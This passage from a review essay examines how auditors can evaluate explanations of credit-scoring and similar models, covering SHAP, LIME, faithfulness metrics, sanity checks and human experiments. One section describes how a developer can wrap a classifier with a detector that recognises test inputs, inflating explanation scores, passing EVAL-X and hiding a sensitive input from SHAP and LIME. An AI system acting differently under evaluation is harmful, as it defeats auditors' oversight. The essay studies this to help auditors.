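fraction of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The rules are readable, so an examiner or anyone else can see that the first one predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, and can object to it.

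COMPAS is limited evidence against deep networks because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would be readable if its owner disclosed it. Comparing it with a three-rule model shows that secrecy and 130 factors did not make COMPAS more accurate, but not that three rules can match a deep network.

*Improving Explanations* (2026) reports that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability remains in dispute. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. They compared readable methods only with one another, so their results don't measure the gap to complex models. The results do suggest that a lender who tried one readable method and found it inaccurate has not shown that readable models are worse. This matters for a rule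 Rudin floats that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Rudin also floats a stricter rule that would ban a black box wherever an equally good readable model exists.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post hoc explanations only approximate a model but argue that they still help. Doctors rely on colleagues' explanations that may not match how those colleagues reached their judgement. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps.

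This is a reasonable defence for clinicians, who can compare the explanation with the X-ray in front of them. It helps auditors much less, because they need to predict what a system will do when circumstances change. In an example from Hatherley and colleagues' footnotes, a manager cites lack of budget when turning down a proposal, but the real reason is fear of losing influence. The budget may be a good justification, but it won't help anyone predict what the manager will do once the money arrives.

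*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) supports using post-hoc methods in science, where an imperfect explanation of a model can still suggest a hypothesis, such as one about a disease, that scientists can then test against nature. This defence doesn't carry over to auditing, because auditors are studying the model itself.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) comes closer to the auditor's situation, in which the party giving the explanation has an interest in the outcome. It finds that post hoc explanations are ambiguous in a way that nobody can resolve in principle, even for standard algorithms on simple datasets. A lender can therefore pick a convenient explanation that the applicant cannot refute. The paper suggests that outsiders examine the black box directly.

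For credit scoring and similar tabular problems, Rudin seems to have the better case, since trying a readable model costs little compared with the harm a hidden flaw could do. Language models and driving policies that work from camera images are another matter. Nobody has built a readable model of comparable ability, so the choice there is between imperfect explanations and none. (For smaller control problems, researchers have trained trees to take over from policy networks.)

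### What a readable model lets an examiner do

Each test in a decision tree names an input, so an examiner can list the personal data that the decisions depend on. *Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025) took a similar approach to published research, looking for types of data that American and European privacy laws regulate. The study used an OpenAI model to help narrow 19,405 article records to 596 articles whose abstracts named the inputs of a decision tree. The model then compared 1,749 inputs with passages from thirteen legal frameworks and labelled 2,329 pairs of input and law as regulated with high confidence.

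A human reviewer checked a sample without seeing the AI's labels. The shares of correct results at the five stages multiply to about 0.415 (0.94 × 0.92 × 0.76 × 0.80 × 0.79), which reduces the estimate to roughly 967 pairs. More than half of the regulated inputs came from healthcare.

The inputs came from abstracts, not from the trees themselves, so researchers could compile the same list for neural networks, whose developers also report their inputs. The advantage of a tree is that an examiner can open it and see whether a health record changes the outcome, at what threshold and for whom. Even with a readable model, someone must still judge whether a law covers an input. The reviewer confirmed only 79% of these decisions, even among the high-confidence labels.

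### Three levels of evaluation

A label such as "simulatable" doesn't establish that a model or an explanation helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways to test whether it does into three levels, according to who takes part in the test and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, real people do the real task. For the loan model, bank examiners would work through a normal review, and the experimenter would count how many find a known flaw with and without the explanation. For collision avoidance, certifiers would search for situations where the policy gives a bad advisory. The experts may do a shortened version of the task to save time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a baseline showing how much a human-written explanation would have helped. This level costs the most and gives the strongest evidence, because it measures the result the auditor cares about.

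In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They can be lay people, which makes larger samples affordable. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a new input, or say what would have to change to produce a different output. For the loan model, they would predict approvals and refusals, and for the policy, the next advisory. Choosing between explanations is the least useful design for auditing, because participants may prefer an explanation that is persuasive but false.

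Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The evaluator computes a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a tree or the number of inputs a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly for types of model that human experiments have already validated, but they also see a place for it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

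Results at each lower level of evaluation are useful only if they predict results at the level above. Suppose a vendor explains a scoring network with a simpler decision tree that approximates it, and reports that the tree now has eight rules instead of forty. This shows only that the tree is shorter. Someone still has to show that people predict the output better from shorter trees before the vendor can claim better interpretability, and that examiners who predict better also find more flaws before it can claim better auditing. Better prediction could easily fail to help examiners here. If the 32 missing rules include the one that captures how the network uses postcodes in a few rare cases, people may predict nearly every decision correctly and still miss the flaw.

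Doshi-Velez and Kim treat these links as open problems and propose a matrix for studying them. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell records how well people performed the task with that method. One cell might show how well a tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. A technique used to recommend films could then estimate the empty cells. It assigns each task i a short list of numbers uᵢ and each method j a list vⱼ, chosen so that the product uᵢ · vⱼ is close to the measured results. The same product predicts the results for untried combinations.

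They hope these numbers will reflect recognisable traits. For tasks, the traits might be the time available, the person's expertise, or whether the question is local or global. For methods, they might be the number of units in an explanation and whether those units are raw inputs, broader concepts or typical examples.

Measuring each cell requires an experiment in a real application, so filling a table of 20 tasks and 15 methods would take 300 experiments. Estimated cells could help an auditor decide which method to try, but they would be weak evidence in a dispute over a particular model, because nobody would have run the relevant test.

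### Twelve properties of an explanation

Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, treat explainability as a matter of degree and break it into twelve properties, grouped by content, presentation and user:

| Group | Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Whether the explanation is faithful to the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
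| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether it distinguishes this output from others |
| Content | Covariate complexity | How complicated the features in it are |
| Presentation | Compactness | Its length |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation |
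| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it reports uncertainty accurately |
| User | Context | Its relevance to the person's needs |
| User | Coherence | Its fit with what the person already believes |
| User | Controllability | Whether the person can adjust or question it |

An evaluator should not combine these into a single score, because an auditor may want some of them to conflict. If a loan network relies on postcodes, a correct explanation will conflict with a credit officer's beliefs about sound lending. The low coherence is then a finding about the model, not a defect in the explanation. Proxies for coherence can also mislead. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of time-series classifiers, measures coherence by whether different explanation methods agree, but they can agree and all be wrong.

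### Classifications for reinforcement learning

Two surveys from 2024 deal specifically with policies. Glanois and colleagues, in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "interpretable" for systems that are readable by design. They look for readability in the inputs, in the model of the environment (its transitions and rewards) and in the decision-making itself. A collision-avoidance network does better on this scheme than on Lipton's because an examiner can read its inputs and rewards, even though its calculation remains opaque. Beaudouin and colleagues similarly consider it far more important for a regulator to understand the objective a system maximises than how it learns from its errors.

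Milani and colleagues' *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* sorts explanations into three groups by subject. Feature-importance explanations identify what in the current state led to an action. The second group covers the learning process or the decision problem, including the rewards and the influence of particular training experiences. Policy-level explanations summarise behaviour over time.

A policy that adjusts credit limits every month might keep raising one customer's limit until the customer falls behind on payments. A feature-importance explanation might show that recent spending triggered the latest increase, which sounds harmless. An examiner would need a policy-level explanation to see the pattern across months, and an account of the rewards to learn that training had rewarded interest income more than repayment.

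Milani and colleagues place policies that are readable by design under feature importance, alongside post hoc scores that may be wrong, so an auditor can't tell from the category whether an explanation is exact.

### Independence, reproducibility and a pass mark

None of these schemes records who chose the explanation, the test cases or the participants. A lender could test its preferred explanation on its own staff, using cases where that explanation works well, and the evaluation would still count as application-grounded.

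Reproducibility is only partly covered. Nauta and colleagues' consistency property concerns whether a method produces the same explanation twice, but two examiners can read the same explanation and reach different conclusions. This can happen even if examiners are accurate on average. If two examiners each correctly judge whether a model is acceptable 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on only 68% of models.

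No pass mark exists even for simulatability, which sounds like the easiest property to test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no specific protocol for measuring it. An earlier study measured how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's output, while the 2020 paper counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The same loan model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. An enforceable requirement would have to specify the examiners, the task, the time allowed and the score. For example, it might require that 18 of 20 bank examiners find a planted postcode rule within a day, and that no more than two report such a rule in a model without one.

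## Tests of explanations that use no human subjects

Functionally-grounded tests replace human subjects with a calculation. They appeal to auditors because two examiners who run the same script on the same model with the same settings should get the same number. But a reproducible number may not measure whether an explanation is true. Most of these tests evaluate feature attributions, and the best-known attribution methods are SHAP and LIME.

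### How SHAP and LIME score inputs

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The players are the inputs, and the gain is the difference between an applicant's score and that of a reference applicant. Suppose a network gives the reference applicant a refusal probability of 0.10 and the real applicant 0.70. If the reference applicant had the real applicant's debts, the probability would be 0.40. With the real applicant's payment history instead, it would be 0.20. Debts therefore add 0.30 if they change first and 0.50 if they change second, an average of 0.40. Payment history adds 0.10 if it changes first and 0.30 if it changes second, an average of 0.20. The two averages sum to 0.60, the full difference between the applicants.

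The exact calculation needs a model run for every combination of inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts a credit model's inputs into six groups, so the calculation takes 2⁶ = 64 runs per reference applicant. With hundreds of separate inputs, the exact calculation is infeasible, so software approximates it. According to the paper, even an exact sum does not show that the reference applicant was suitable. Regulation B's two comparison groups raise the same difficulty, because they can produce different main reasons for the same refusal.

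LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of one applicant's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original record. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Because LIME alters the records at random, a second run can produce a different explanation.

### Fidelity of a surrogate

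LIME's linear model is a surrogate for the area around one applicant. Other surrogates, such as a small decision tree, imitate the whole model. To measure fidelity, an evaluator runs the surrogate and the original on the same inputs and computes

fidelity = number of inputs on which they agree ÷ number of inputs tested.

A high fidelity score shows that the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on inputs like those in the test, but it can mean very little when most outputs are the same. If a network approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 90% and is wrong about every refusal. An auditor should therefore ask for separate figures for approvals and refusals. Even then, a surrogate can miss a rare rule and still score well. If five of the 100 refusals were based on postcode and the surrogate gets only those wrong, it matches 95% of refusals and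 99.5% of all decisions.

Ward, in *Interpretability evaluation*, notes a trade-off between fidelity and ease of understanding. A larger tree can usually match the network more closely, but fewer people can understand it, so a fidelity figure needs to be reported with the surrogate's size. Fidelity measures only how well the outputs agree, and two models can agree without relying on the same inputs, as Rudin's COMPAS example showed.

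### Removing the inputs that an explanation names

Removal tests check an explanation against the model's own behaviour. Let R be the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and let p be the probability the model gives to its original output. DeYoung and colleagues defined two scores for *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks:

comprehensiveness = p(all inputs) − p(all inputs except R)

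sufficiency = p(all inputs) − p(only R)

Suppose a loan model refuses an applicant with probability 0.80, and an explanation ranks debts and missed payments highest. Without those two inputs the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. With only those two it is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means the refusal depended on the named inputs. Low sufficiency is good, because it means those inputs nearly produce the refusal by themselves. (Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency, so an auditor comparing two test reports has to check which version each one uses.)

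The two scores can favour different explanations. Take another applicant with a refusal probability of 0.80, for whom debts and missed payments carry much of the same information:

| Stated reason | p with only this input | p without it | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Income | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

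Debts score higher than income on sufficiency but lower on comprehensiveness. The comprehensiveness scores differ because the model can use missed payments when debts are absent but has no substitute for income.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. The third is infidelity, which tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. An evaluator alters the input, uses the attribution scores to predict how much the output will change, and averages the squared errors:

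infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)².

In the SHAP example, the score for debts predicts that replacing the applicant's debts with the reference value will lower the refusal probability by 0.40. The probability actually falls by 0.50, from 0.70 to 0.20, so the squared error is 0.01. The SHAP scores were exact, but they mispredict this change because the effect of debts depends on payment history, and a single score per input can't represent that dependence.

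All of these tests require the evaluator to "remove" an input, which is difficult. Deleting words from a film review leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data. A loan model usually can't run without a figure for income, so the evaluator has to substitute one, such as zero or the average. Substituted values can describe an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. In a collision-avoidance network, a distance of zero means that the aircraft have met. If the output changes, the evaluator can't tell whether the input mattered or the model was reacting to an unusual case.

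One remedy is to retrain the model on data with the important inputs removed. But Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that the retrained model is no longer the one under audit.

### Better scores for the same explanation

Hsia and colleagues also showed how far a developer could exploit the differences between these test cases and ordinary text. They trained a detector to tell whether an input was an original text, only the highlighted words, or the text without those words, and put it in front of an ordinary classifier. The combined system returned the classifier's usual output for original texts, full confidence in the original prediction for highlighted words alone, and zero confidence in that prediction for texts without those words.

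On film reviews, this trick raised one explanation method's average comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the system's accuracy on the original reviews or its explanations of them. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME, the highest-scoring real method, achieved without the trick.

Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a test designed to catch explanations that merely encode the prediction. EVAL-X trains a separate model to recover the correct label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the words most typical of whatever label the classifier had predicted. With ten words highlighted, the separate model reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews, which was close enough to pass by their criterion. Any classifier that made the same prediction would have received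 the same explanation, so the explanation contained no information about how this particular classifier worked.

A lender would have to cheat deliberately to do this. An auditor who could read the code might find the detector, but one with black-box access would see only excellent scores. Hsia and colleagues cite earlier work that used a similar wrapper to hide a sensitive input from SHAP and LIME. Hiding an input is worse for an auditor than inflating a score, because it makes the explanation itself false. Replacing removed inputs with values that produce realistic applicants would probably help, since the system could then no longer distinguish test inputs from real applications.

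### Scrambling the weights

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing an explanation method by replacing some or all of a network's trained weights with random numbers, running the method again and comparing the two explanations. Their paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrates the idea with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. One simple explanation of this function is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), which measures how sensitive the output is to each input, so new weights produce a new explanation. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so an explanation that barely changes afterward cannot be describing it.

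A second version of the check compares the network with one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular image methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's weights or training data, although they had done well on other metrics. A map that traces the edges of an object looks sensible to a person regardless of what the network is doing.

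The check is still in use, but its result depends on how the evaluator sets it up. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared maps before and after scrambling with two measures of correlation, and one showed more similarity than the other. An auditor would therefore need to choose the measure and the cut-off in advance. The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the check on those images.

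Checking whether an explanation changes when the model's weights change can rule out some bad methods, but it can't show that an explanation is right. A method that gave new random scores on every run would also pass.

### Planting the cause

An evaluator who builds the model can know the right explanation beforehand. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* did this by training one model to recognise the shape in an image and another to recognise the digit. A correct explanation should highlight the shape for the first model and the digit for the second, even when both receive the same image. *XAI-Units* (2025) turns the approach into a benchmark for feature attribution, modelled on the unit tests that programmers use to check small pieces of software.

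To test an explanation method on loan decisions, an evaluator could train some networks on records in which postcode decides certain refusals, and others on records in which it plays no part. The evaluator would then measure how often the method ranks postcode first when postcode was the cause, and how often it does so when it was not. Both figures are needed because a method that always ranked postcode first would score perfectly on the first. A simpler variant needs no training. The evaluator cuts an input's connections to the rest of the network, so that the input cannot affect the output, and counts any nonzero score the method gives that input as an error.

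Planting a known rule in a network is the most convincing kind of functional test, because the evaluator can mark each explanation right or wrong. However, the network may not have learned the rule as intended. If the rule uses postcode, for example, the network might rely on income instead, so the evaluator has to change postcodes and confirm that the output changes. A method that finds an obvious planted rule may also miss a subtle one that arose in ordinary training.

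### Size, and how hard a model is to question

The easiest proxies to compute measure the size of an explanation. They include the number of inputs with a non-zero score (sparsity), the number of rules and the depth of a tree. Studies of policies also use the length of a program or the time it takes to choose an action. These measures are unambiguous, but on their own they favor smaller explanations, so an empty one would get the best score.

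Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use a different proxy: how much work a computer needs to answer standard questions about a model's decisions. They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Translated to loans, their questions are:

- Smallest change: could changing at most k facts about the applicant reverse the decision?
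- Shortest sufficient reason: is there a set of at most k facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are?
- Checking a reason: does this particular set of facts guarantee the decision?
- Counting: if some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval?

| Question | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
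| Shortest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of computing steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

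In a linear model, the smallest change to an applicant's facts that would reverse a refusal is easy to find. The computer ranks the facts by how much each one contributes to the refusal, then flips them in order, starting with the largest contributor, until the decision changes. In a neural network, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so no such ranking is reliable.

The table supports the common view that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models, but it does not rank trees against linear models. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree. Counting is hard for linear models, though Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can approximate the count efficiently, which is not possible for networks under standard assumptions. They also show that, if a further conjecture holds, the smallest-change question is strictly harder for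 networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6, at least when the weights are not too long. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this analysis from single decisions to whole models.

These results describe the worst case for a class of models, so they don't establish anything about a particular model. For example, a network with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible cases, and a computer can quickly check them all. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to measure human understanding.

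An auditor can run the model once to check a claim that a certain change would have reversed a refusal, the kind of statement suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Showing that no smaller change would have worked is much harder for a large network, so the auditor may be unable to tell whether the company left out an easier change.

The row on checking a reason also shows why the sufficiency score is weak. A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible value of the other inputs, but the removal test tries only one or a few sets of replacement values.

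### A trial on consumer lending

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports the largest public test of these tools in lending, conducted with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, on data from a US credit bureau. The researchers built two simple models to predict default (a logistic regression and a small neural network, with 44 inputs each) and two complex ones (a larger neural network and a model that combines many decision trees, both using hundreds of inputs). They took 3,000 credit card applicants whom the tree-based model would have refused and had each explanation tool list four reasons per applicant. Five companies submitted results for this task, and the research team added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

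Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess devised two indirect tests of what they call fidelity, which is closer to what "faithfulness" means here. The nearest-neighbour test finds other applicants who closely match the refused person on the four named inputs. If the model would approve many of them, something else must have caused the refusal. The perturbation test changes the four inputs in the applicant's favour where possible and measures how far the predicted probability of default falls. Both tests use four randomly chosen inputs as a baseline.

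| | Complex models: matching applicants approved | Complex models: change in default probability | Logistic regression: matching applicants approved | Logistic regression: change in default probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive scores | 4% | −0.04 | 9% | −0.07 |
| LIME | 28% | +0.01 | 18% | −0.12 |
| Random inputs | 33% | 0.00 | 27% | +0.01 |

On the complex models, SHAP clearly outperformed LIME, which did little better than chance. The results also depended on how the tools used SHAP. Some picked the four inputs with the largest scores in either direction, so they could list facts that had counted in the applicant's favour as reasons for refusal. For these tools, the model would have approved up to 24% of the matching applicants.

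The two tests rank the tools differently on the logistic regression. SHAP did better on the test that uses matching applicants, and LIME did better on the test that uses changed inputs. A vendor of either tool could have published only the column that favored it and claimed to have the more accurate product.

The nearest-neighbour test can also mislead auditors by passing a tool that names the wrong input. If a model relies on postcode and a tool names income, applicants who match on income may well live in similar areas, which would let the tool pass. Blattner and Spiess partly addressed this by changing the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. On the complex models, the inputs named by the better SHAP tools always had more effect than their closest correlates. The inputs named by LIME had more effect in just over half of the comparisons.

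Even the reasons given by the better SHAP tools explained only part of a refusal. Changing all four brought an average of just 13% of applicants below the refusal threshold. When a model has hundreds of inputs, four of them rarely decide the outcome. The tools also did not always give the same four reasons. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. Grouping related inputs raised the figure for the complex models to about 2.3.

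Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a workshop paper from the same project, that accurate reasons did not lead directly to fairer models. Dropping the inputs named as drivers of a gap between groups made models less accurate but no less discriminatory. Automated searches for fairer models did better.

The study could compare tools with one another and with chance, but could not measure how often a stated reason was true. Its models were also simpler to build than those lenders use, and it did not test the wording that applicants receive. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) nevertheless argues that lenders can evaluate such tools systematically without knowing the true explanation. That seems right for rejecting bad tools, but to approve a good one, an auditor would also want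 a test with a planted cause.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examines whether reasons stay the same when a lender refits its model, using a coefficient from 0 to 1, where higher values mean greater consistency. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on lenders' explanations, including the 2022 one that told lenders to validate their explanation methods. Regulation B still requires lenders to give accurate reasons.

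### Choosing a metric for a legal duty

Faithfulness metrics often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports evidence that several popular ones correlate only weakly, so the method one metric ranks highest may rank last on another. It recommends using several metrics and publishing their disagreements. Tests of the explanations that language models write in words can disagree too. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests of whether such an explanation was faithful gave opposite results on 48% of cases in a set of common-sense questions, averaged over four models, which is about as often as two coin tosses would differ.

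Shanklin and colleagues argue that the term "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that the purpose of the explanation should determine them. An evaluator must decide how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons would test that claim, and how to combine the results. They apply this argument to the notices of reasons that US lenders send when they refuse credit, using a procedure that a bank had proposed. The legal setting justifies some of the bank's choices but not others.

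Matching the test to the explanation's purpose is more useful to an auditor than searching for one correct metric. A refusal notice lists the main factors that counted against an applicant, so a test of the notice should compare the applicant with people the lender accepted or with applicants in general, and should ignore factors that helped. An examiner looking for a forbidden reason, such as postcode, needs to know whether it affects any decisions at all, and a test of only the top four reasons would miss it if it always ranked fifth.

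Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, link the metrics to law more directly. They identify the properties that the AI Act's explanation duties, including those in Articles 13, 14 and 86, call for: faithfulness, robustness and low complexity. They then rate ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property and combine the ratings into a compliance score for each article. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature. SHAP gets 5 both for naming only inputs that matter and for not missing any, while LIME gets 2 for each.

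Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores only rank the ten methods against one another and do not prove compliance. Auditors should be even more cautious, because each rating covers a method in general, and implementations of the same method can differ. SHAP's top ratings are for exact SHAP values, which a lender with hundreds of inputs cannot compute. In the lending study, tools that all used SHAP gave good or mediocre reasons depending on whether they ignored the factors in the applicant's favour.

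## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Only an experiment with people can establish that an explanation helps them understand a model better, even if the explanation scores well for comprehensiveness or fidelity. Researchers seldom run such experiments. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human experiment" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those reported a test with people, which is 0.7% of the total.

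The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers, so they counted a paper as having no test if it tested its method on people but didn't use one of those phrases. Nauta and colleagues surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had evaluated a method with users, which still means that most explanation methods reach auditors without being tested on people. An earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite found no user testing in 17 of 25 reinforcement learning papers.

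Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors.

### The tasks and their control groups

Researchers use five main tasks. For the loan model they would look like this:

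| Task | What the participant does | What the control group sees |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks the better of two explanations | Often there is no control group |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's decision on an applicant | The applicant's details, with no explanation |
| Counterfactual simulation | Says what change would reverse the decision | The details and the decision, with no explanation |
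| Error detection | Spots a wrong decision or a flawed model | The model's decisions alone |
| Real task | Carries out a model review | The reviewer's usual tools |

Forced choice takes little effort to run, even with experts. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), three mortgage professionals, each with at least 14 years' experience, chose between two anonymised explanations of the same loan decision. They also rated each explanation for the relevance of its reasons, its fit with the decision and how well it conveyed why the decision was made. A false explanation could be chosen and rated highly, because neither task requires the expert to check what the model did. One remedy would be to include explanations written for a different model and count how often the experts prefer them.

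In forward simulation, people predict a model's output, and their predictions can be checked against the actual output. However, an explanation can reveal the answer. If it highlights "missed payments" and "high debts", people can guess that the model refused the applicant without learning how it weighs the two factors. Careful experimenters therefore hide whether each factor counted for or against the applicant, or remove the explanation and test people on new applicants.

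The term "counterfactual simulation" now covers two tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim used it for a task in which the participant proposes a change that would produce a different output, which is closer to what a refused applicant needs. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the experimenter changes the input and the participant predicts the new output, a task closer to what an auditor needs.

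Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people do both forward simulation (predicting the output) and the original counterfactual task (finding a change that would alter the output), over 27,600 trials. Small neural networks sorted wines or mushrooms into two classes from six attributes, and participants saw an explanation as weights, a decision tree or both. They did worse on the counterfactual task. Weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most with the mushrooms, where they did not. Participants also found trees harder to recall than to read. A lender therefore can't show that an explanation is interpretable just by pointing to its format.

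Asking people whether they like an explanation can't replace any of these tasks, because they may well like a false one. Trust is an even worse measure, since an auditor who understands a flawed model should trust it less.

### Visible weights and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 lay participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions. The groups differed in whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and in whether participants could see its weights. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

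For each new apartment, participants in these two experiments guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the guess and e the person's own estimate, then

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − e|.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model had the lowest simulation error. Those who saw all eight weights had the highest error, predicting the model less accurately than people who saw no weights. An examiner with a calculator can reproduce any score from a loan model with a dozen weights, but the full list may hinder someone judging by eye.

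The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high, and a large deviation was the right response. People who could see the $350,000 figure deviated less from the prediction than people who saw a black box, although the figure could have alerted them to the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

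People who saw the model's weights probably corrected its mistakes less well because the weights distracted them from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost vanished among participants who read a note that the apartment was unusual.

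This suggests an easy precaution for auditors, which is to pick out the odd cases and write down what a sound model should do with them before opening the explanation. The evidence for it is fairly thin, though. The experiments had only two unusual apartments, and for the other one, neither of the first two experiments found a significant difference in deviation between people who could see the weights and people who couldn't. The participants were also estimating prices, whereas an auditor would be looking for faults.

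### Speed, accuracy and copied mistakes

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, combined speed and accuracy in one number, the information transfer rate:

ITR = I(H, M) ÷ t.

H stands for the labels people give, M for the model's labels, and t for the average time per answer in seconds. I is mutual information in bits. It is 0 when the two sets of labels are unrelated, and 1 when they always match and the two possible labels are equally common.

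Mechanical Turk workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories or judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The control group read plain text. Other workers saw the same text with three words highlighted, chosen either by LIME or by COVAR, a simpler method that picks words whose presence goes most closely with the model's predictions. The workers never saw the predictions themselves. Schmidt and Biessmann calculated the rate against the true labels as well as against the model's, in bits per second:

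| Task and comparison | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, true labels | 0.165 | 0.187 | 0.197 |
| Films, true labels | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Books, model's labels | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
| Films, model's labels | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |

Schmidt and Biessmann cite the rise from 0.028 to 0.060 as evidence that explanations can more than double "audit productivity". By "audit" they mean labelling texts correctly, which is very different from examining a model.

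The doubling also comes from fairly small changes in accuracy and speed. With COVAR, accuracy on film reviews rose from 78.0% to 84.5%, and the time per review fell from 8.9 to 6.7 seconds. If errors fall evenly on positive and negative reviews, 78.0% accuracy corresponds to about 0.24 bits per review and 84.5% to about 0.38. Dividing by the times gives about 0.027 and 0.057 bits per second, close to the reported figures. Saving two seconds per review matters to a company that labels thousands of them, but makes little difference to a bank validator who has a week to examine one model.

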